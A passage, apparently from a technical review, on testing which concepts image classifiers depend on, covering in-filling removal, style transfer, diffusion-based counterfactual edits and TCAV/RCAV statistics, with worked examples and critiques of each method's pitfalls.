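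The classifier recognised an airship in one photograph with a probability of 0.970. Replacing the airship lowered the probability to 0.052, while replacing an arbitrary patch of sky instead lowered it to 0.811, and the test selected that patch as well. The fill looked unrealistic, and Burns and colleagues found that poor fills explained many of the counterintuitive selections. The one-shot rule is vulnerable to this because it uses negative differences to estimate the number of chance findings. If poor fills usually lower the score, irrelevant regions produce mostly positive differences and the estimate is too low.

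Burns and colleagues suggest using a second model to reject unrealistic fills. The tester should reject them before seeing the classifier's scores, since otherwise the choice of fills could itself create a difference in the scores.

### OCCAM

*OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) automates the procedure with newer models. Gemma 3, a language model that accepts images, lists the concepts in a photograph. SAM 3 outlines each one, and LaMa, an in-filling network, replaces them one at a time. The contribution of a concept is the original score minus the score after replacement. The user doesn't need to supply a list of concepts or have access to the classifier's internals.

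The researchers compared OCCAM with CE-FAM, a method that locates concepts using the classifier's internal activations. They used 15,380 images from Broden, a dataset with labelled objects, parts and materials. OCCAM produced usable regions for 99.6% of the images and CE-FAM for 82.0%. The table shows how much the classifier's confidence in its original prediction fell, in percent, when a concept was removed. The average drop is over all the concepts removed from an image, and the largest drop is for the most influential one.

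| Classifier | Average drop, OCCAM | Average drop, CE-FAM | Largest drop, OCCAM | Largest drop, CE-FAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 51.8 | 49.1 | 95.9 | 87.8 |
| ResNet50 | 47.2 | 44.2 | 93.9 | 84.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 49.7 | 46.2 | 96.2 | 87.0 |

Both measures tend to overstate the effect of a concept. The formula for the drop counts any rise in confidence as zero, so replacements that moved the score up and down at random would still have a positive average drop. The largest drop tends to be too high for a different reason. If a tester measures many effects and reports the largest, chance has probably helped to make it the largest, a problem Burns and colleagues mention in connection with earlier methods.

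The drop in score after one fill is an effect size, which estimates how much the score changes but does not limit the rate of false findings. With a single fill, the smallest p-value the randomization test can give is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. The one-shot test also uses a single fill, but it controls errors by comparing the drops with the rises across many regions. OCCAM's contribution scores do not use this comparison. Averaging them over many images reduces chance variation, but not a bias shared by the fills.

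### Does a low FID rule out artefacts?

Russo and colleagues address this bias with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two collections of images. An Inception network turns every image into an embedding. If the embeddings of the two collections have means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, then

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The FID is zero if the means and covariances match. Between original and edited images it was 0.76 on Broden and 1.20 on ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with outlined objects. Russo and colleagues conclude that the drops in confidence reflect genuine effects of removing the concepts, not visual degradation.

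The low FID values show that the edited images resemble the originals as a collection, but artefacts could still have affected the classifier. Edits of the kind that barely changed the FID cut the classifiers' confidence by about half on average. If the FID stays low when an edit removes an object that matters to the classifier, it could also stay low when an edit adds an artefact that matters to it.

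Tang and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They compared 15 removal methods, including their own, on 400 crowded scenes. ObjectClear had the best (lowest) FID, 11.67, while DORS had 12.93. But ObjectClear was much more likely to fill the gap with something that should not be there. It scored 28.75 on a measure that counts newly generated objects, where lower is better, while DORS scored 1.25.

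A better check is to fill a region of the same size and shape that should not matter, such as a piece of sky, and measure how far the score falls. In the airship photograph, filling a piece of sky lowered the score by 0.159, which gives some idea of how much of the 0.918 drop from filling the airship might be due to filling alone.

Testers can also repeat the experiment with a different in-filling model. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026) did this in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, a study of how 19 vision-language models describe scenes. They removed objects with Nano Banana 2, an image-editing model, to create 1,306 altered versions of 307 photographs. Two people checked each removal, and the researchers reviewed any that either person flagged. They then repeated all the removals with MAT, an older model that has a different design and leaves more visible traces. The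 main differences between the vision-language models and human viewers remained, so it is unlikely that a peculiarity of one in-filling model caused them, although two models can still share a weakness.

### Changing the material instead

Removing an object can show that something about it matters, but not which property. In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025), researchers replaced harbour seals with ice, and a seal detector then found nothing in 36 of 44 images. The researchers conclude that the detector relies on the seals' shape and not on the background. The result is evidence against reliance on the background, but removing a seal also removes its colour, texture and contrast with the ice. The researchers also tried replacing the seals with boats, but only 20 of the 44 attempts produced a plausible boat.

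Another approach is to leave the object in place and change its appearance. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, located concepts with segmentation models and repainted them using style transfer, which gives a region the texture of another picture while keeping much of the region's structure. They used 14 styles, including snow, gravel, wood and graffiti, with three source pictures for each, and measured how much the classifier's accuracy fell on images containing the concept.

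Restyling grass cut the accuracy of the network VGG16 by 25% on croquet balls but did not change it on collies. Restyling trees cut the accuracy of another network, ResNet-50, by more than 30% on three-toed sloths, but cut VGG16's by less than 5%. Both networks were trained on ImageNet, so one cannot tell how much a particular classifier relies on trees just from knowing that sloths usually appear in them.

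Restyling is particularly useful for backgrounds. Wen and colleagues did not remove sky, sea or ground because removing such large parts of a scene distorts it too much. In the boat example, an in-filling model would probably replace the water with more water. Style transfer could turn the water into gravel and leave the hull where it is.

A tree painted with graffiti still has a trunk and branches, so the prediction of a classifier that responds to branches may not change. The result also depends on the style. Graffiti and autumn colours generally lowered accuracy more than wood or metal, and giving plants a floral texture lowered accuracy on damselflies 15% more than making the plants snowy. Some of the loss may occur because the pictures look unusual. Santurkar and colleagues report averages over several styles with 95% confidence intervals. Averaging makes the estimates less dependent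 on one style, but the intervals do not control the false discovery rate across all pairs of class and concept.

### Shadows, reflections and outlines

Objects affect pixels outside their outline. *EffectLearner* (2026), on removing objects from video, lists shadows, reflections, emitted light, and physical traces such as ripples, wakes and splashes. Both *OmniEraser* (2025) and *Precise Object and Effect Removal with Adaptive Target-Aware Attention* (2025) observe that in-filling often leaves these effects behind. If a boat's hull is removed but its reflection stays in the water, the score of a classifier that responds to either the hull or the reflection will stay high, and the hull will seem not to matter.

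Whether the hull's reflection should be removed depends on the hypothesis. Burns and colleagues' tests keep everything outside the chosen region fixed, so the reflection stays unless the tester includes it in the mask. If the hypothesis is instead about an intervention on the hull, the hull's effects change too, so the reflection has to disappear. Newer removal methods learn to remove reflections too, using pairs of images with and without an object. OmniEraser's training data contain more than 100,000 samples taken from video, and Zhou and colleagues assembled 280,000 pairs.

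Methods that can change pixels outside the mask may also make unwanted changes there. Tang and colleagues found that some altered the colour or appearance of other objects. Copying the original pixels back into the area outside the mask would undo such changes, but it would also restore the removed object's shadow. Wen and colleagues instead measured how much each image had changed outside the mask. The amount of change correlated only weakly with the size of the removed object (−0.166) and could not explain why the models depended more on object size than people did.

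The gap itself can reveal what was there. A grey patch in the shape of a boat still looks like a boat. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analysed this using mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For the class C, the mask M and the filled image x′,

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

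The left side is the total information the filled image contains about the class. The first term on the right is the information it contains when the mask is already known, the second is the information in the mask alone, and the third is the information the mask adds when the filled image is already known. If the fill is a recognisable colour that appears nowhere else, the mask is visible in the image, so the third term is zero and the left side includes all of the mask's information about the class. For example, if the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right, the position of a black patch is enough to determine the answer.

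Rong and colleagues studied classifiers retrained on altered images, but a mask's outline can also influence an existing classifier. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) controls for this with a "broken" mask, whose shape should be little help in identifying the class. If accuracy is higher with the object-shaped mask than with the broken one, the classifier is probably using the outline. A rectangular mask hides the object's shape, but it also covers neighbouring objects and may itself resemble a box or crate. Researchers still correct for the effect of outlines. For instance, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses the method of Rong and colleagues.

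A realistic fill makes the outline harder to see, although *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) warns that generative models can introduce artefacts of their own. Vision transformers need no fill, because they process each patch of the image as a separate token and the tester can leave out the tokens for a region. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows images that these networks still classify correctly after losing tokens, while ResNet-50 assigns the masked versions to plausible but wrong classes. However, the tester needs access to the network's tokens, and patches follow an object's outline only roughly. The positions of the remaining tokens also show where the gap is.

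### When similar objects are nearby

In-filling models fill a gap based on its surroundings, so if a boat is removed from a scene with other boats, the model may add another one. Tang and colleagues trace this to self-attention, which lets each part of an image draw information from similar parts elsewhere. Their method, DORS, uses SAM 3 to find objects that resemble the removed one and limits how much the gap can draw on them. On their crowded scenes, artefacts covered 55.7% of the masked area with FLUX.1 Fill, a general in-filling model, and 0.7% with DORS.

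If the in-filling model draws a new boat, the score will stay high and the test will miss the original boat's contribution. Testers can easily catch this by looking at the filled images. They can't catch it from the scores alone, because the score would also stay high if the classifier ignored boats.

Even perfect removal of an object can miss its contribution when other objects provide the same evidence. In a photograph of three boats, removing any one may leave the score unchanged because two remain. Testing each boat separately would then suggest that none matters, so the tester has to remove all three together. Wen and colleagues merged the masks of objects that had the same name and lay less than 30 pixels apart, so a heart made of candles, for example, counted as one object. Removing one object can also make another more important. In some of the seal images, the detector became more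 confident about one seal after the researchers removed another.

### Large objects

Large objects are harder to replace convincingly. In most ImageNet classes, the boxes around the labelled objects cover about half of the image on average, according to *Corner Cases* (2025), so the in-filling model has to generate much of the scene after an object is removed. *Corner Cases* treats high accuracy on such images as a sign that the classifier relies on the background. This is reasonable if nothing of the object remains, but a visible outline could also keep accuracy high.

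Wen and colleagues discarded masks that covered more than 30% of the image. Such a limit improves the fills, but it would exclude the main object in many ImageNet photographs. Russo and colleagues excluded masks from the comparison with CE-FAM only if they covered at least 99% of the image, so some of the drops may come from replacing most of it.

In a separate experiment on vision-language models, Russo and colleagues adjusted each concept's importance for its size, ranked the concepts for each model, and removed up to three of the most influential ones from the images. The accuracy of one version of CLIP fell from 0.69 to 0.23 when they removed the third-ranked concept, and to 0.07 when they removed all three. For SigLIP, a similar model, accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.29 and 0.14, respectively. Russo and colleagues suggest that SigLIP may rely on more widely distributed evidence. Measuring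 how much of the loss is specific to these concepts would require comparing it with the loss from filling randomly chosen regions of the same size.

### Concepts without a region

Replacing a region only works for concepts that occupy one. OCCAM discards a concept if SAM 3 cannot outline it, so properties such as "blurred" or "evening light" may never be tested, whether or not the classifier uses them.

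Even with a mask, filling the region may not isolate the concept being tested. In OCCAM's analysis of volleyball pictures, "youth" was one of the most influential concepts for SigLIP. But youth is a property of a person, so its mask has to cover some or all of that person. Filling the region removes the face, hair or clothes along with the person's apparent age, and the score may fall because of any of these changes. Testing youth itself requires editing the image so that the player stays in it but looks older.

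## Generating images in which only the concept changes

Making a volleyball player look older changes the skin, hair and face shape together, and changing the lighting to evening alters nearly every pixel. For concepts like these, and for many textures, a generative model has to redraw the whole image with the concept altered, and the classifier then scores both versions. Almost any concept can be tested this way, but because the model redraws everything, it may also change things that the tester wanted to keep.

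### The causal concept effect

Goyal and colleagues describe the link between a concept and a score with a causal graph. Arrows lead from the concepts to the image, and one more arrow leads from the image to the score. The concepts C₀, …, C_k can be objects, but also conditions such as night-time. As an equation,

I = g(C₀, …, C_k, ε),

where I is the image, g is the process that turns the concepts into a picture, and ε stands for everything else that varies. The graph also links the concepts with each other, since some of them tend to occur together. An intervention sets C₀ to a chosen value before g produces the image.

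For a concept that is either present (1) or absent (0), the causal concept effect is the difference between two expected scores:

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C₀ = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C₀ = 0)],

where f(I) is the classifier score of the image. Comparing real images with and without the concept gives a different quantity, ConExp:

ConExp = E[f(I) | C₀ = 1] − E[f(I) | C₀ = 0].

In the boat example, the hull has a ConExp of 0.48 because hulls tend to appear with water, but its causal concept effect is 0.

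The tester can run the classifier on any image, so the hard part is generating the images with g. The effect also depends on g. Pasting the same cut-out of a car into every street scene can give a different effect from photographing streets with cars in them. Because the causal concept effect is an average, opposite effects can cancel. If evening light raises the score by 0.2 in half of the photographs and lowers it by 0.2 in the other half, the causal concept effect is zero.

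### Estimates compared with known effects

Goyal and colleagues approximated g with a conditional variational autoencoder. This network has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short code, and a decoder, which draws an image from a code, a class label and a concept value. They estimated the effect in two ways:

- **Decoder only.** Draw random codes, decode each one with and without the concept, and average the difference in score.
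- **Encode and decode.** Compute the code of a real image, decode it with the opposite concept value, and compare the new image's score with the original's. This version also works for a single photograph.

They then built datasets in which they could change the concept directly, so that they knew its true effect. One uses the horizontal and vertical bars described earlier, with colour as the concept. In another, the classifier distinguishes bathrooms from showers, and the concept is an object cut from a different photograph and pasted into the scene, always at the same size and place. They chose bathrooms and showers because they are easy to confuse, and with more distinct scenes the classifiers did not use the object. The table shows how often the concept appeared in each class, followed by the true effect and the estimates.

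| Data | Concept in class 1 / class 2 | True effect | Decoder only | Encode and decode | ConExp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Bars | 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| Bars | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Bars | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Scenes | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Scenes | 95% / 5% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.79 |
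| Scenes | 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| Scenes | 99% / 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 |

The decoder-only estimate was always within about 0.06 of the true effect, whereas ConExp was always too high. The encode-and-decode estimate was often only about half the true effect, and in one case it was 0.04 instead of 0.39, possibly because the code of a real image still contains the old colour, so changing the concept value alters the picture too little. This problem affects testers who want to explain the prediction for a particular photograph, because they have to start from that photograph.

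A third dataset contained coloured handwritten digits, with a typical colour for each digit. Goyal and colleagues averaged the absolute change over all ten class probabilities. Even if recolouring moves all the probability from one digit to another, only two of the ten values change by 1, so the maximum is 0.2. As they weakened the link between digit and colour, the true effect fell from 0.094 to 0.058. Both estimates stayed within 0.005 of it, while ConExp fell from 0.154 to 0.118. Generative models with a convolutional encoder, the kind designed for images, gave estimates 8–49% closer to the truth than those with a simpler encoder.

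The true effect was unknown for photographs of celebrities, where the classifier predicted whether a face was male or female and the concept was blonde hair. As a reference, Goyal and colleagues used the effect measured with StarGAN, another generative model, which recolours hair realistically. When 99% of the women and 1% of the men in the training data were blonde, the reference effect was 0.523, the decoder-only estimate 0.585, the encode-and-decode estimate 0.513 and ConExp 0.752. The close match between 0.523 and 0.513 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reference also came from editing real images with a generative model. If both models changed the hair too little, the two estimates would still be close.

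Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks for when the true effect is unknown. Changing the class should have a large effect, and changing a concept that is irrelevant by design should have almost none. On the digits, changing the class had an effect of 0.152 out of a possible 0.2, and changing a random dummy concept had an effect of 0.003. They stress that passing these checks does not prove an estimate correct. The dummy concept is also an easy test because it is unrelated to everything else in the picture. A harder test would use a concept that the classifier ignores but that often appears with the class.

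### Editing with diffusion models

Most recent methods use a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps, guided by a text or an embedding. A typical test has five steps:

1. Encode the original image x so that the model can reproduce it.
2. Decode it without any change to get a reconstruction, x̂.
3. Change one condition, such as the fur colour, and decode again to get the edited image, x′.
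4. Run the classifier on all three images.
5. Measure which other concepts changed between x̂ and x′.

The reconstruction makes it possible to split the change in score into two parts:

f(x) − f(x′) = [f(x) − f(x̂)] + [f(x̂) − f(x′)].

If the classifier scores the original image 0.90, the reconstruction 0.80 and the edited image 0.60, then redrawing the image lowered the score by 0.10 and the edit lowered it by another 0.20. That 0.20 includes the effect of anything the edit changed besides the concept.

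Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, vary the strength of the edit. At each step, a diffusion model predicts the noise it should remove, both with the text instruction and without it. The editor then uses

e = e_without + s · (e_with − e_without),

so a larger s gives a stronger edit. Penzel and Denzler used this to darken an animal's fur gradually, and measured the average change in the classifier's output per step. They compared three classifiers for cats and dogs: one trained on ordinary photographs, one on dark cats and light dogs, and one on light cats and dark dogs. For a photograph of a dog, the average change was 0.0099 for the ordinary classifier and 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased ones. Only the biased classifiers changed their answer, so the measure on its own hardly revealed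 the bias. Changing the lighting of the background had an effect of at most 0.0006.

They also tested for significance by shuffling the order of the outputs 10,000 times. Even a background effect of 0.00006 was significant at the 0.01 level. The test distinguishes a systematic response from noise, but a side effect that grows with the strength of the edit also produces one, so a significant result does not show that the named concept caused the change.

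In *DEPICT*, Jabbour, Kondas and colleagues (2024) edit a whole test set through its captions. They shuffle one concept among the captions, generate new images from them and measure how much worse the classifier does than on images generated from the unshuffled captions. Using generated images for both removes losses due to generation alone. In one experiment, they trained three classifiers to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays while relying heavily on the patient's age, sex or body mass index. The table shows the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive image scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one (guessing gives 0.5).

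| Classifier relies on | Real images | Generated images | Concept shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Sex | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Body mass index | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.70 |

The drops are large, but shuffling these concepts also affected how well a separate detector recognised findings such as lung opacity and lung lesions. Jabbour and colleagues therefore advise caution, since part of the drop could come from changes to the lungs in the generated images. Generation was harder for everyday scenes, where only three of six ordinary scene classifiers performed similarly on real and generated photographs.

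### Five skin-cancer classifiers

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless look-alikes, including two smartphone apps. They altered images until the classifier's prediction changed, then asked dermatologists what was different, rather than choosing a concept to change beforehand.

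For each classifier, DeGrave and colleagues trained a generator to produce two new versions of a photograph, one that the classifier would label benign and one that it would label malignant. Comparing the two generated versions guards against changes that the generator makes to every image. The generator was trained alongside a second network, which was trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. In an earlier form of the technique, the second network compared generated images only with real images that had received the same prediction. This encouraged the generator to copy anything typical of those real images, even features that the classifier didn't use. DeGrave and colleagues instead had the second network compare generated images with all real images.

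Two dermatologists discarded images with visible artefacts and then examined pairs based on 192 photographs for each classifier, without knowing which version was which. The most frequent difference was darker pigmentation of the lesion, which dermatologists also consider. But the pairs also differed in hair, the texture of the surrounding skin, and how pink the image was. For one classifier, the dermatologists noted a pinker background in 42% of the pairs based on photographs taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. These frequencies do not measure how much each difference affects the classifier's prediction, since a change too subtle for a dermatologist to notice can still affect it.

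The two versions usually differ in several ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of one attribute. DeGrave and colleagues isolated the effect of the pink tint without a generative model, by shifting the colours of 20,260 images with a formula and running the classifiers again. Pinker images received lower malignancy scores from DeepDerm, an academic classifier, and higher ones from Scanoma, one of the apps. Both results matched what the dermatologists had seen, and the largest change was a drop of 0.17 for DeepDerm. Most of the other attributes have no such formula. For example, darker background skin made the classifiers more likely to predict melanoma, but DeGrave and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was skin tone or lighting, either of which would be a concern for patients with dark skin.

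### Changing a car's colour

*SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether networks still meet a requirement when an irrelevant feature of the image changes. For example, a self-driving car must not accelerate when another vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane, whatever that vehicle's colour. For each feature, the researchers took 100 images on which the network met the requirement and edited each one ten times with Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, a diffusion model that follows text instructions. A vision-language model then described what had changed in the edited images on which the network failed, and the next round tested those changes separately. This revealed failures with teal vehicles, a colour that was not on the original list.

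| Requirement | Edit | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| Do not accelerate towards a nearby vehicle | green vehicle | 39.7% |
| | blue vehicle | 11.3% |
| | truck | 10.5% |
| | green truck | 25.5% |
| Do not steer left from the leftmost lane | lighting | 29.1% |
| | traffic-light pole | 26.7% |
| | lighting and traffic-light pole | 51.3% |

On average, 16.3% of the tests failed, including those on networks for two rovers. The effects are not additive, since a green truck caused fewer failures than a green vehicle in general. The network had handled all the original images correctly, so any disturbance from the editing could only add failures. Reconstructing the images without a requested change would show how many failures this disturbance adds. Editing the background produced no failures for four of the driving requirements, which is some evidence that redrawing alone is not enough to cause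 them.

Mozumder and colleagues also checked whether the requirement still applied after the edit, for example whether a vehicle was still nearby, and found that it did in 93.4% of cases. This check does not show that only the named feature changed. An edit that turned a car green and also moved it from 9 metres away to 5 would pass, although the shorter distance might have changed the network's response.

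### How edits go wrong

Concepts that occur together in the training data tend to change together in the edited images, a problem known as entanglement. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier for blond hair trained on celebrity faces, where the label is correlated with being female and wearing heavy makeup. Methods that take the most direct route to a different prediction may change the hair, the apparent sex and the makeup at once. The tester then can't attribute even a large change in the score to hair.

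Their own method, DiDAE, changes one component of the image's embedding at a time. If z is the embedding and v the direction of the component, the new embedding is

z′ = z + δv,

where the limits seen in real data determine the step δ. A diffusion model then draws the image for z′. Bender and colleagues count an edit as verified if the classifier changes its answer and the intended component really moved. In a classifier for freight cars and passenger cars, they found 40 verified changes for a component named "tracks". Retraining the classifier to ignore it raised average accuracy across groups with and without tracks from 96.4% to 97.2%, which removed about a fifth of the remaining errors. The edited images also showed that the name was slightly wrong. The component did not represent rails anywhere in the picture, but a central view along a receding track. A tester who had trusted the name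 would have drawn a conclusion about the wrong concept.

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets users switch concepts on and off while deliberately preserving the correlations between features. This helps keep the images plausible, but if makeup changes along with hair, the result no longer isolates the effect of hair. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (Rasal, Kori and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that lets users adjust the trade-off between making the requested change and keeping the same person or object.

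An edit can also change the prediction while barely changing the concept, because neural networks sometimes respond to faint patterns that people cannot see. A method that uses the classifier's gradients to search for an edit that changes the prediction may find such a pattern. Bender and colleagues report that this often happens with these methods. Editors that only follow a text instruction have no access to the classifier, so they do not search for these patterns, but their artefacts may still affect the prediction.

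Other edits would create combinations that cannot exist. For example, adding "truck" has to remove "saloon car", because a vehicle cannot be both. Goyal and colleagues handle a concept with several values, such as colour, by comparing one value with another instead of presence with absence. SeFaR lets users mark features as mutually exclusive. But many combinations are possible but implausible. If a tester asks for a four-year-old version of a bearded man, the model can remove the beard, which changes a second concept, or draw a bearded child, which the classifier has probably never seen. Limiting each component to its usual range does not prevent implausible combinations, because the age and the beard are each normal on their own.

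### Checking the edited images

An independent concept detector can measure side effects on thousands of images. Its output should match the edited concept's new value and stay the same for all other concepts. Jabbour and colleagues' detector revealed the changes in the lungs this way. However, a detector only covers the concepts on its list, and its errors can be mistaken for editing errors. Mozumder and colleagues' detectors classified 8.7% of the edited driving images as no longer meeting the conditions of the requirement, but the detectors' average accuracy was 94.5%, so many of those cases may be detector errors. Only 71.4% of images passed after edits to tree density, but inspecting the images suggested that the true share was higher.

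People can notice changes that nobody thought to list. DeGrave and colleagues' dermatologists at first described differences in their own words, which brought up unexpected attributes. Describing 20 pairs took about half an hour, so 960 pairs (192 for each of five classifiers) would take each expert 24 hours. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging based on diffusion models* (2025) reports that experts could not tell generated photographs of the retina from real ones, but identified generated cross-sectional scans more often than chance. This tests only realism, and even a perfectly realistic image may show a different patient, so raters should compare it with the original and list every difference.

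The easiest check is to reconstruct the image without editing it, which shows how much redrawing alone affects the classifier's score. But a generative model that reproduces a face perfectly may still add makeup when asked for blond hair. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) warns that an edit may not be meaningful even if reconstructions are stable, the edited image is similar to the original and the prediction changes.

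If the concept occupies a specific part of the image, the tester can also check where the pixels changed. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses a detector and a segmentation model to outline the intended region, then requires enough change inside it and little outside. This would catch an edit that removes a pedestrian while repainting a car, but not one that changes the car's model along with its colour. The check cannot be applied to lighting, because a lighting edit is supposed to change the whole picture.

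## Measuring sensitivity along a concept direction inside the network

A tester with access to the network's internals can move the image's embedding slightly towards the concept and measure how the classifier score changes, instead of redrawing the image. The best-known method of this kind is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), from Kim and colleagues. It leaves the network unchanged and avoids the artefacts of generated images, but its result depends on a direction fitted to a small set of pictures, and that direction may not represent the intended concept.

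### From example pictures to a TCAV score

A tester can divide the network into an encoder f and a function g at any layer, with h = f(x) as that layer's embedding. To test whether stripes matter for the class "zebra" in one layer, the tester takes five steps:

1. Collect pictures of stripes and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the encoder and fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups of embeddings.
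3. Take the vector c that is perpendicular to the boundary between the groups and points towards the stripes. This is the concept activation vector.
4. For each zebra picture, compute the directional derivative S(x) = ∇g(h)·c, where ∇g(h) lists the derivatives of the zebra score with respect to the entries of h.
5. Report the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive.

The derivative is the rate at which the zebra score changes as the embedding starts to move along c. If the embedding has two entries, with ∇g(h) = (2, −1) and c = (0.6, 0.8), the derivative is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a tiny step towards stripes raises the score. If 83 of 100 zebra pictures have a positive derivative, the TCAV score is 0.83.

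Kim and colleagues applied the method to two widely used networks and found, among other things, that red contributed to predictions of "fire engine" and "female" to predictions of "apron". They also tested a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. A type of aneurysm that doctors associate with higher grades had a fairly high score for grade 1, which may help explain why the network often graded grade 1 cases as 2.

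### Is 0.83 more than chance?

The 100 derivatives all use the same vector, so 83 positive values are weaker evidence against chance than 83 heads in 100 coin tosses would be. In the extreme case where g is linear, g(h) = w·h, the derivative is w·c for every picture. Any vector c that is not orthogonal to w then has a TCAV score of 0 or 1, even if it represents no concept.

Kim and colleagues therefore refit the vector with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, compare the scores with those of vectors fitted to random pictures alone. Suppose ten stripe vectors have a mean score of 0.83 and a standard deviation of 0.05, while ten random vectors have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.15. Then

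t = (0.83 − 0.50) / √(0.05²/10 + 0.15²/10) = 0.33 / 0.05 = 6.6,

and the p-value is below 0.001.

The t-test result overstates the evidence, because the test compares two means and does not check how often a single random vector would score 0.83. That score is only 2.2 standard deviations above the random mean, so if the random scores are roughly normal, about 3% of random vectors would be at least as far from 0.5. The t-test also becomes more sensitive with every additional run. With 500 runs on each side and the same standard deviations, a mean of 0.53 would give t = 4.2, which is again highly significant even though the concept hardly differs from a random direction.

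### A finite step and a stricter test

*Robust Semantic Interpretability* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2021) changes both the test and the score. Its method, Robust Concept Activation Vectors (RCAV), keeps the example pictures but repeatedly shuffles their labels, so that the "concept" group contains a random mixture, and fits a vector to each shuffled set. The p-value is the share of shuffled vectors whose score is at least as far from 0.5 as the real vector's score. In the zebra example, the p-value would be about 0.03 if the shuffled vectors varied as much as the random ones. The paper also applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With five layers, the threshold would be 0.01, and stripes would no longer be significant.

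For the score, they replace the derivative with the effect of a step of length a:

s(x) = g(h + a·c/‖c‖) − g(h),

where g is now the class probability. A derivative captures only the slope at the starting point. The slope may be slightly negative even though a longer step would raise the probability considerably.

Pfau and colleagues checked for false positives by testing colours for the class "apron" and textures for "great white shark", two pairings that seemed unrelated. The table shows how often textures were significant for sharks under each combination of test and score, before correction for multiple testing.

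| Test | Finite step | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | 13% | 60% |
| Vectors drawn at random | 40% | 80% |
| t-test | 93% | 100% |

Both changes are needed. After correction, RCAV gave no significant results for either pair, while the original method still gave one in every layer. Some of those results may be real, since the network may use colour to recognise aprons, but a test that always gives a significant result cannot distinguish relevant concepts from irrelevant ones.

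In another experiment, Pfau and colleagues trained a network on images of lymph node tissue, with the contrast raised in the cancerous samples. They then measured the network's true sensitivity to contrast by changing the contrast of each test image by 3%. RCAV correctly predicted which of two images was more sensitive to contrast in 83–92% of pairs, depending on the layer, compared with 45–70% for the derivative and 50% for guessing. On pictures of clothes with artificial textures, RCAV was correct for only 64% of pairs and the derivative for 53%. Pfau and colleagues found that in most layers of that network, the effect of a texture varied too much between images for a single vector to capture.

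### What a significant score establishes

A significant TCAV score shows that the classifier score tends to rise (or fall) along the fitted direction more consistently than along random directions. The TCAV score depends only on the sign of the local sensitivity. It does not show that the stripes in a picture contributed to the picture's classifier score, because the method never removes them. A classifier might rely entirely on stripes to recognize a zebra but not respond to more of them, because the picture already has enough.

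The method also does not hold other concepts fixed. Suppose the example pictures for "hull" mostly show boats on water, and the fitted vector is

c = 0.95 c_hull + 0.30 c_water.

Suppose a classifier does not respond to hulls, so that ∇g(h)·c_hull = 0, but does respond to water, with ∇g(h)·c_water = 2 for every photograph. The derivative is then 0.95 × 0 + 0.30 × 2 = 0.6 for every photograph, so "hull" gets a TCAV score of 1. The score depends only on the derivative's sign, so it would still be 1 if the water component were 0.01 instead of 0.30.

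Nicolson and colleagues produced this error with artificial images in which triangles were the only red shapes. For the class "striped triangles", the "red" vector had a high TCAV score. The network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test images, so it probably did not rely on redness. The score was high because the vectors for "red" and "triangle" pointed in similar directions.

### How much the result varies with the random pictures

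Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that a tester may get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next just from drawing different random pictures. They measure the variability of a concept activation vector as the sum of the variances of its entries, and prove that under mild conditions this sum falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures.

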